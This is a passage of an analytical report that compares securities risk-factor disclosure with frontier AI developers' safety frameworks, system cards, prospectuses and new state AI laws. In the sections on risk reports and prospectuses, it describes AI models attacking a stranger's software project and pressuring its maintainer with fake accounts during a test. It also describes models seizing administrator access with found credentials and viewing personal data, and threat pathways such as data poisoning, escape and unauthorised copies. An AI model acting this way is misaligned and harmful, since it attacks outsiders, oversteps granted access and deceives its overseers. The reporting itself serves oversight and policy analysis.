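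Unlike the 2020 amendments, the safe harbor addresses the motive for writing boilerplate. But an event that affects most companies can affect them very differently. COVID-19, which would presumably have qualified, closed restaurants but helped some food companies. If a restaurant chain could safely say nothing about its exposure, investors would lose important information. Whether it could would depend on whether the rule excused companies only from mentioning the event or also from explaining its particular effects on them. Atkins's wording seems to include the effects, since it refers to the "impacts" of events.

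Even a successful shared list might not shorten the sections much. Companies that use the "General Risk Factors" caption put about five of their risks under it. If every company could remove five average-length risk factors out of 32, the typical section would fall from 14.3 pages to about 12, its length before the 2020 amendments. Larger cuts would have to come from risks that companies currently present as specific to them.

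### How issuers and investors replied

Business groups mostly argued for legal protection. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce supported a safe harbor for events that would affect most companies. Two other proposals responded to the court rulings on risks that had already occurred. The stock exchange operator Nasdaq wanted the SEC to state that risk factors concern only the future, which would make it harder for shareholders to argue that a warning misled them about the present. The law firm Jones Day suggested treating risk factors as management's opinions, much as Kahn had proposed.

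Others on the company side suggested changes to the text itself, including a page limit, more cross-references and an end to the required summary. The packaging manufacturer Greif said companies should describe only the risks unique to them.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) also recommended litigation safe harbors. The committee, a research group with members from finance, business, law and universities, noted that the number of risk factors had kept rising after 2020 and that the amendments had come without changes to securities litigation. The committee would keep quarterly updates of material developments, which it considers valuable to investors. Jasmine Wang, who teaches commerce at the University of Virginia, likewise told Bloomberg Government that changes to disclosure and litigation have to go together.

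Investors mostly agreed that the text is poor, but many opposed reducing liability. The New York City Comptroller, whose office helps oversee the city's pension funds, wrote that "liability drives reliability". CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, accepted that fear of lawsuits produces boilerplate that doesn't help investors, but opposed replacing companies' own disclosures with a general list. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, argued that when a risk is common to many industries, investors most need to know how each company is exposed and what it plans to do about it. This is a direct objection to both of Atkins's ideas, which would let companies say less about those risks.

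Some companies had suggested that notices on their websites should count as risk disclosure. MassPRIM, which manages pension money in Massachusetts, replied that investors would then have to collect the information from several places. A shared list outside the annual report could create a similar problem if investors had to check when it last changed and which parts applied to the company.

The CFA Institute (2026), a professional association of investment analysts and managers, told the SEC in May that the real problems for investors were missing information and boilerplate, not too much to read. Modern software can process long filings quickly, but it can't recover facts that a company never disclosed. The institute also inferred that few companies felt overburdened, because only four issuers had commented. That count seems incomplete, since Greif had written by April. Companies may also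 prefer to let business groups speak for them.

The institute's own figures for seven of the largest US technology companies show how space is divided in their latest 10-Ks.

| Company | Pages of risk factors | Pages of management's discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 15 | 14 |
| Amazon | 11 | 11 |
| Apple | 12 | 6 |
| Meta | 37 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 14 | 14 |
| Nvidia | 19 | 9 |
| Tesla | 15 | 13 |

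All seven companies spend at least as many pages on risk factors as on explaining their results, and Apple and Nvidia spend about twice as many. The comparison supports the institute's view that length and information are separate problems. Cutting Apple's risk factors in half would shorten the filing but would not add information to the six pages on its results.

### What lawyers made of the safe harbor

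In *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling*, Goudreault, Jensen and Ormsbee (2026), lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders, doubted that either idea would work as intended. They argued that a shared list might not make companies less eager to write exhaustive lists of their own, because companies use those lists to defend themselves against fraud claims. They also objected that the safe harbor would judge materiality from the company's point of view, when the law has long judged it from a reasonable investor's. Their firm makes money from such lawsuits, but their first point agrees with the evidence on how companies respond to court rulings.

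They also asked whether the safe harbor would have protected Facebook when it described the misuse of user data as a hypothetical risk. That seems doubtful under Atkins's wording, because the misuse of one company's data is not an event that affects most companies, and Facebook's problem was more a misleading statement than a missing one. But most large companies face some risk of data misuse, so a loosely written rule could give a company in Facebook's position an argument it does not have now.

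In any case, it would be hard to tell which events the safe harbor covers. Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, a legal commentary, expects the safe harbor to reduce both SEC enforcement and private litigation, but notes that courts could disagree about which events are reasonably likely to "affect most companies". A drought, for instance, may be a serious problem for food producers and irrelevant to software companies. Until courts settled such cases, a cautious company would probably keep its drought warning, because including it would still have almost no downside.

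### Where reform stands

The main disclosure proposals that followed in 2026 dealt with subjects other than risk factors. The CHRO Association (2026), which represents heads of human resources, describes two from May. One would let public companies report earnings twice a year instead of quarterly, and the other would simplify the categories that determine how much a company must file. The first could affect risk factors indirectly, because companies that stopped filing quarterly reports would have fewer regular occasions to update them.

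On 13 November, the SEC (2026) proposed changes to Item 402, which covers executive and director pay. Among other changes, companies would usually have to report the pay of two executives instead of five or more. The SEC's announcement does not mention risk factors.

None of these proposals is aimed at Item 105, and the SEC does not appear to have formally proposed a risk-factor rule by early December 2026. The shared list and the new safe harbor apparently remain ideas from a speech, and the 2020 version of the rule still applies.

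## How do AI developers' documents score on the same tests?

Researchers have applied only some of the tests for risk factors to AI developers' published documents. They have measured in detail how safety frameworks change, but know much less about the wording of system cards or whether their warnings predict harm. Two frontier AI developers filed prospectuses in 2026, so readers can now compare what these companies tell investors about a hazard with what they tell the public.

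### Counting the changes that developers don't announce

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after a 2024 summit on AI in Seoul. Seven of them had revised theirs at least once. The study compares twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traces 710 commitments, meaning statements in which a developer undertakes to do something, at any strength from "must" to "may". The method has four steps:

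1. Find each old commitment's counterpart in the new version, then look for new commitments that had no predecessor.
2. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result.
3. Label the commitment as strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or added.
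4. Read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and decide whether someone who read nothing else would learn of the change and its direction.

Three revisions show the possible results of the last step. Meta announced that its response to a model above its "high" risk threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu counts that weakening as announced. Microsoft changed its promised discussions of framework improvements from every six months to every twelve, but wrote only "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog. That change is partly announced, because a reader learns that the interval changed but not whether it got longer or shorter. OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models with only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items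 in its changelog covers this, so the change is silent.

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ material changes

Developers gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 252 ÷ 392 = 64% on the strict measure, which includes partly announced changes, and 118 ÷ 392 = 30% on the lenient one.

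| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

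xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, made the other four revisions. They contained 88 material changes, and xAI published no account of any of them. Because calculating the rate requires a published account for comparison, the overall figures exclude xAI, the developer that explained the least.

A longer explanation didn't necessarily give readers more information. Anthropic's account of its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, ran to over 14,000 words but listed only three separate items. It explained at length why the company was loosening its promises to act alone, but omitted that the company had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate tended to be lower when the developer listed more items (a rank correlation of −0.58) and was only weakly related to word count (−0.24). With eight cases,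 either correlation could be due to chance.

Anthropic publishes a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for most of its revisions, but it did not publish one for that revision. Zhu treats redlined revisions as having no unannounced changes and checked one of them in full. The redline marked all five material changes, but the changelog and version history published with it left two unannounced on the strict reading.

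### Promises that became weaker

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75%, weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counts changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, and without them the share is 70%. Developers also added 173 commitments. If these are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. None of these percentages shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because losing one promise to stop training a dangerous model could matter more than gaining ten promises about paperwork.

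Developers were less open about weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were less likely to make the direction clear when a commitment became weaker. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", and the company described its thresholds as "sharpened" when it announced the revision.

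Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. The first is that the staff who write a changelog may record the changes they intended and overlook the rest. That would explain why many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often than other changes. The second is that organisations may advertise what they add and keep quiet about what they loosen, which fits the pattern better. Zhu doesn't infer an intention to hide anything, since the staff may simply be proud of the new parts.

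In *Lazy Prices*, the bad news was often in added text, such as the word "substantial" in Baxter's warning. In a safety framework, it can also be in a deleted number or a "will" changed to "may". Someone who reads only the new version can't tell that the number was there or that the wording was stronger.

### How firm the numbers are

A version of Claude, whose developer is one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually, had the model repeat the coding three times, and re-examined 249 rows on which any repeat disagreed. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50, but no second person coded the changes independently of Zhu.

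The coders agreed closely on which changes were material and on their direction. They agreed much less on whether a change was announced or only partly announced, where the two other models' agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Those models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55% for the sample, compared with 58% from Zhu's codes.

The strict rate was more stable than the lenient rate. It fell from 67% before the re-examination to 64% after the final review, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. Both rates also depend on the size of the unit counted. If each section counts as one unit, and one announced change makes the whole section count as announced, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

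No similar count exists for other regulated documents, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high. The study also excludes system cards, because they describe a model at one moment and contain few standing promises, so it can't show whether developers alter a card after publishing it. Zhu did find nine framework files that developers had replaced with changed text under the same web address or version label, two of them with material changes.

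### The case for itemised changes

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Rules in California and the European Union already require some explanation of a revision, but a general explanation can satisfy them. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement.

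Under this proposal, Microsoft would have written that it had cut its reviews from twice a year to once a year. According to Zhu, a redline would meet the requirement with little effort, although readers had to work out the direction of two of the five changes in the study's redline. A redline also marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted promise, so a list of changes sorted by importance would save readers more time.

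Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions. But the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document, so readers can't check the changes it lists. An itemised list is useful only if the old text stays available, as it does for companies that file on EDGAR.

### What the documents leave out

Other researchers score the documents at a single point in time. Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, in what Zhu calls the most thorough assessment so far. They also listed the changes two developers made to their frameworks during the study, and observed that without a changelog an outsider can't tell whether a developer is adapting its framework or weakening it.

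The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition is from 2025, covers a wider range of information about how companies build and release their models. According to Zhu's summary, developers became more transparent at first and then less so. Risk-factor sections, by contrast, have grown almost every year since they became compulsory. One would expect this difference if developers disclose voluntarily and can stop when the information becomes commercially sensitive. It doesn't show that the longer filings are more useful, because the index counts kinds of information, while the studies of filings mostly count words.

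A checklist score can also be too generous, because a developer may get credit for covering a subject regardless of what it writes, much as a keyword search would have credited Yahoo for its general warnings.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 100,000 test results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, model cards, papers and company blogs, and checked whether each came with the minimum information needed to repeat the test, such as the settings used to generate the model's answers. At least one item of this information was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported the same result, the outside groups had provided 16.6% of the items and the developers none.

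For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Some of the missing settings may be published outside the researchers' databases. Even so, a reader usually has a single number, often from the company selling the model, and no way to reproduce it.

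These results suggest that specificity would be a poor guide to a system card's quality. A system card full of model names, dates and percentages would score high on Hope and colleagues' measure, which counts "94% on a cybersecurity test" as specific whether or not anyone can repeat the test. None of these studies calculates the specificity or standardization of system cards, so they don't show how system cards compare with risk factors on either measure.

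Developers also use their most capable models inside the company, sometimes before release. No standard specifies what they should report about this use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Some have given general descriptions. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos model was widely used internally late in its development, and OpenAI wrote that its researchers used its coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run.

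Charnock and colleagues suggest more exact questions, such as how long the models work without human direction and what share of the changes to the code that trains new models a human expert reviews. A developer that answered "eight hours" and "30%" would tell readers far more than one that wrote "we use our models for coding", and it could not easily reuse the answers the following year. The researchers recognise that such details could help competitors or attract criticism, and suggest giving the most sensitive ones only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

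### What repeats and what doesn't

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, its version of a framework compliance report, and their contents pages show that much of the structure carries over from one to the next. The report on Claude Opus 4.6 and the later one on Claude Mythos Preview both describe pathways by which a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, could cause serious harm. Four have identical titles in both reports: planting weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models, poisoning the data used to train later models, escaping to operate independently, and running unauthorised copies inside the company.

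The earlier report also had separate headings for sabotage within other AI developers and within governments, which the later one lacks. Anthropic may have discussed these dangers elsewhere in the text, but a reader who compares the two lists will know to check. Repetition makes such differences easier to notice, as it does in 10-Ks.

Reports that repeat the same headings can still have specific contents. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), picks out several of the company's own failures. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had let the grading process put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which could teach them to write what the grader rewards. It had also run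 unmonitored, unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. A competitor couldn't copy these passages into its own report, and a lawyer concerned only with liability would probably have advised against some of them.

### Mythos 5 and the July 2026 test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity task with internet access and the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said,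 when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

Anthropic's earlier risk reports covered related dangers but gave them a low probability. Before August, the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low". The six pathways named in the contents of the Mythos Preview report mostly concern a model that undermines Anthropic's own research or escapes its control. Attacking a stranger's project during an assigned task doesn't fit any of them closely, though it could come under the last heading, "Other pathways". The report suggests that the company was mainly looking for a different kind of danger, but it was about an earlier model, so it isn't a failed forecast for Mythos 5.

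In its August report, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the institute's test when it published the report, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. According to the post, Anthropic's view at the time was that its models were not misaligned beyond trying to do a good job at the task they were given. In October, the company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These judgments can both be true, since a model may lie because it is trying to finish its task. Still, the August rating left out some of the most relevant evidence that existed at the time.

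Testing whether the warnings have predictive value would take a comparison of models with and without them, not a single incident, and there are far fewer major models than company filings. Suppose developers release 40 major models in a year, half the system cards include a warning about attacks on outsiders, and four incidents follow. Even if three of the four involve models with a warning, the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers would also have to decide which incidents a card should have covered, because testers run many models with safeguards off, while a system card mainly describes the product customers will use.

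### AI warnings in ordinary companies' filings

Most of the AI risks that investors read about come from companies that don't develop advanced models. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the share of 10-Ks mentioning AI anywhere rose from 13% for 2020 to 51% for 2024. Mentions in risk factors grew fastest, and the share of companies with them increased sevenfold from 2022 to 2024. But the 2024 filings averaged only 2.7 different sentences about AI risk per company.

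The researchers read 444 of the sentences and sorted them by topic. The sentences came from 50 companies: the ten largest technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI as a risk for the first time but did not mention it in the description of their business. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Companies were also paying more attention to cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems. This order of priorities suits a document about an investment, but it is nearly the reverse of the order in a system card, which puts the model's possible effects on other people first.

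When harm to other people appears in risk factors, companies often describe it as harm to themselves. *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's "Judgment Day"?* (Ervine, 2026), a post for securities lawyers, quotes a warning that AI products with a controversial effect on human rights, privacy or employment could damage the company's reputation. Almost any software company could use the same warning. Ervine hoped that the AI developers then preparing to sell shares would find a new way to word it.

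### Anthropic's prospectus and its risk reports

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its first sale of shares to the public, became available on 26 October. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). They take up over 90 pages, about a third of the document. Such warnings can help the company under the bespeaks-caution doctrine, but the 1995 safe harbor does not cover first public offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found much of the text repetitive and wrote that such filings are mostly boilerplate but that the important parts still matter.

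The danger from the company's own models appears both in the prospectus and in the risk reports, so it allows a direct comparison.

| | Prospectus, October 2026 | Risk reports, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What has happened | Four models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests | Agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and a model was trained on misaligned behaviour |
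| What could happen | Misaligned models could undermine research or introduce weaknesses into systems and future models | Named pathways, such as poisoned training data and unauthorised copies |
| How serious it is | A catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover | The risk from misalignment is "low", up from "very low" |

The prospectus is more precise than its format would suggest. In one of the four cases, as Mills describes it, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. SEC staff have discouraged this kind of mitigating language in risk factors, but here it also shows how the company interprets the event.

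Other passages use wording that companies have learned from court rulings on hypothetical warnings. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic states that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" make it hard for a shareholder to argue later that the company presented a real problem as only a possibility. But the sentence contains no names, dates or figures, so its specificity is 0, and a reader can't tell how often the safeguards failed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a more useful admission, that the company's ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives. Investors can infer that a future rating of "low" could deserve less confidence than the present one.

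The prospectus is vaguest about the largest risk. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. The sentence doesn't name anyone who holds this view or give their estimate of the likelihood. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Item 105 doesn't require a probability, but an investor would get a weaker impression of the danger from that sentence than from Amodei's remarks. Mowshowitz argues that the company plays down the danger and wants to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

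Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains instead that Anthropic covers the risks to shareholders at great length but says little about the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. System cards and risk reports already partly serve that purpose, but they don't have a prospectus's legal status, and few shareholders are likely to read them as well as the prospectus.

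### SpaceX's prospectus and xAI's framework

SpaceX, which owns xAI, made its registration statement public in May 2026, and its warnings about Grok are quite specific. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that the company named the chatbot's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as sources of regulatory and reputational risk, and set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) adds that the filing lists the European, Californian and New York laws that apply to xAI. In a news report, Satter, Wang and Dastin quote the filing's warning that inquiries could lead to the company losing access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past".

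Critics still found gaps in SpaceX's filing. Satter and colleagues observe that SpaceX gave one Irish investigation as its example, although xAI faced scrutiny around the world. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, the SOC Investment Group, which represents shareholders, complained that SpaceX had left out Elon Musk's March statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

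xAI's safety framework became less specific over the same period. The version of December 2025 had a numerical limit for releasing a model: it had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. In the version of June 2026, Zhu found only a general statement that xAI applies acceptance criteria to each risk, with no account of the change. So within about six weeks, the parent company described to investors, by name, the product features that might lead to fines, while its subsidiary removed a measurable safety limit without telling readers. Shareholders can sue over the first document, which may be why the lawyers took more care with it. But the two documents also cover different dangers, and a single company can't show how much of the contrast is due to the law. OpenAI would make a useful third case, but it filed its draft prospectus confidentially, as CBS News'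 *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports.

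## How do the law, the readers and the checks differ for AI documents?

Shareholders who think SpaceX's prospectus misled them can sue. Readers of xAI's safety framework have no comparable right, although three US states have passed laws on what such documents must contain. These laws make part of a voluntary practice mandatory, as the SEC did with risk factors in 2005. But they carry smaller penalties than securities law, leave enforcement to state officials, and mainly serve readers who don't own shares.

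### What developers must publish

The first of these laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages the risk from models it uses internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

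Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. A system card could therefore comply without mentioning biased answers, harm to users' mental health or ordinary errors.

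New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amended version, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026. One difference is that New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. California's law doesn't include those two words. They are the closest any of the state laws comes to requiring specificity, but the act doesn't say how much detail is enough.

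Illinois followed in July with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It adds an annual audit and requires machine-readable risk summaries, so that outsiders can verify claims about models more easily.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
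| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

The European Union relies more on reports to a regulator. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and developers can sign a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office each update to their safety framework, as Zhu notes. For each model, they also file a report that must describe how they use the model, including any use in developing or evaluating other models.

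Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so, for example, if the provider gives it misleading information in response to a formal request. For a provider with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's limit for one violation.

### Misleading statements and good faith

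All three states prohibit a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the required documents, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. Each law exempts a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

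None of these laws protects a claim because it comes with warnings, as the 1995 safe harbor does for forecasts. The state exemption covers only statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith. It therefore doesn't protect an executive who knows that a claim about a model is false, however many warnings come with it, or one who sincerely believes a careless claim.

Warnings could still help a developer indirectly. If it published a safety claim together with its doubts about the underlying test, it could argue that the claim was reasonable. A general statement that AI can behave unpredictably would presumably do little to support a particular claim, so the exemption gives developers some reason to write specific caveats.

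The state laws also put less pressure on developers to list every danger than securities law puts on companies. In securities cases, judges who found warnings inadequate most often objected that the company had left out a risk, which encourages long lists. New York's law originally banned both false statements and knowing omissions in the required documents, according to the National Law Review, but the amended ban mentions only statements. A large developer that leaves out the results of a required risk assessment could still face a penalty for publishing an incomplete report. Leaving out a fact can also make another statement misleading. But a developer that never assessed a danger has little legal reason to mention it.

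The word "material" is also less clear in the AI laws than in securities law, because the AI laws don't say whose decision counts. If a model failed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, the result would matter to a health agency but might not matter to a business choosing a coding assistant.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. By comparison, Alphabet paid $350 million to settle the shareholder suit over its outdated risk factors.

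A large developer can also face a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. Skipping a test breaks the law if the developer wrote "we will test every model for this danger before release", but probably doesn't if it wrote "we may test models where appropriate". Weakened commitments like those Zhu counted could reduce developers' legal exposure, though competition between developers might also explain them.

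### A bill that would have rewarded disclosure

A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), came much closer to a safe harbor. A developer would not be liable if its model contributed, by certain routes such as a biological weapon, to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or to at least $1 billion in damage. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release.

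The protocol need only contain a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing, risk thresholds and safeguards. For each threshold, the developer would give an illustrative summary of actions it "may" take. Unlike the 1995 securities law, the bill doesn't require the disclosure to be meaningful, so a developer could probably qualify for protection with text that gave the public very little information. The protection would also be broader than under the 1995 law, since it would cover deaths and destruction instead of misleading forecasts.

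OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, told Fortune (2026) that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for a weak requirement. Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable for some harms to children. In April, experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Illinois later enacted SB 315, which contains no such protection from liability.

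### Could a warning help or hurt in other lawsuits?

The three state laws leave other legal claims in place. By their express terms, the New York and Illinois acts create no private right to sue, but injured people can still sue under ordinary product-liability law, and consumers under laws against deceptive selling. In either kind of case, both sides could use a system card as evidence.

Product-liability law generally requires a seller to warn users about dangers it knows or should know about. A clear warning can therefore help a developer, but it also proves that the developer knew about the danger. Courts are still deciding when software counts as a product.

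Suppose a system card reports that a model recommended a dangerous dose in 3 of 100 test questions about medicines. A hospital uses the model without anyone checking its answers, and a patient is harmed. If the hospital sues, the developer can reply that the card warned it. But the patient never saw the card, and her lawyer can cite the same warning to show that the developer knew about the defect and released the model anyway. If the model could reasonably have been made safer, the warning may not excuse the developer.

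If the card had said only that "the model can make mistakes", the patient's lawyer would have less evidence of what the developer knew. But the hospital could argue more convincingly that nobody had told it about the danger. The best wording for the developer therefore depends on who sues. Judges have ruled on too few such cases to show which effect is larger, so there is no equivalent yet for system cards of the finding that vague risk factors did better in securities suits.

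Under consumer-protection law, much depends on what customers saw. A caveat on page 150 of a system card may not correct an advertisement that calls a chatbot safe for children. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, began an inquiry into companion chatbots and asked companies what they had told users and parents about the products' negative effects and intended audiences. If a company's system card describes a danger that its advertising denies, a regulator can use the card against the company.

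### When two records disagree

Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), lawyers at Cooley, argue in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that the risk of such contradictions will grow as developers file more documents. In their view, every required report, whether published or sent to a regulator, creates a record that a court can compare with what the company told its investors and customers. A contradiction could lead to both a penalty under an AI law and a suit for fraud. The lawyers cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023.

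Their main example is Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but the law required it to tell regulators what had happened. The full account became public only after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit.

Investors sued that December, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan allowed key claims to proceed. According to Pao and colleagues, the judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found that the gaps between them were enough, at that stage, to support claims that the statements were false and that the company had acted with the state of mind required for fraud.

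The judge also rejected Cruise's argument that "fully driverless" and "Level 4 autonomy", two terms it had used to describe its cars, meant the same thing. In the judge's view, investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that the cars had no safety driver in them, which was true. "Level 4" has a technical definition in an industry standard, so the court could test Cruise's claim against it.

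A similar mismatch could arise at an AI developer. Pao and colleagues imagine a transparency report that describes an incident-reporting system for one family of models, while the chief executive later tells investors that the system covers everything customers build. They also cite a new Connecticut law that requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' reports about catastrophic risk. If a developer told investors that the danger was remote, shareholders could use those summaries to argue that its leaders knew otherwise.

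The argument rests mainly on one early ruling about an accident that had already happened. Shareholders may also have trouble obtaining the evidence. The state laws exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests, and shareholders usually can't demand a company's documents until their suit survives a motion to dismiss. In the Cruise case, though, the regulators' account was already public. A published system card is therefore easier to use against a developer than a confidential report. This may discourage developers from putting damaging details in the card.

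### Does plain language mean vague language?

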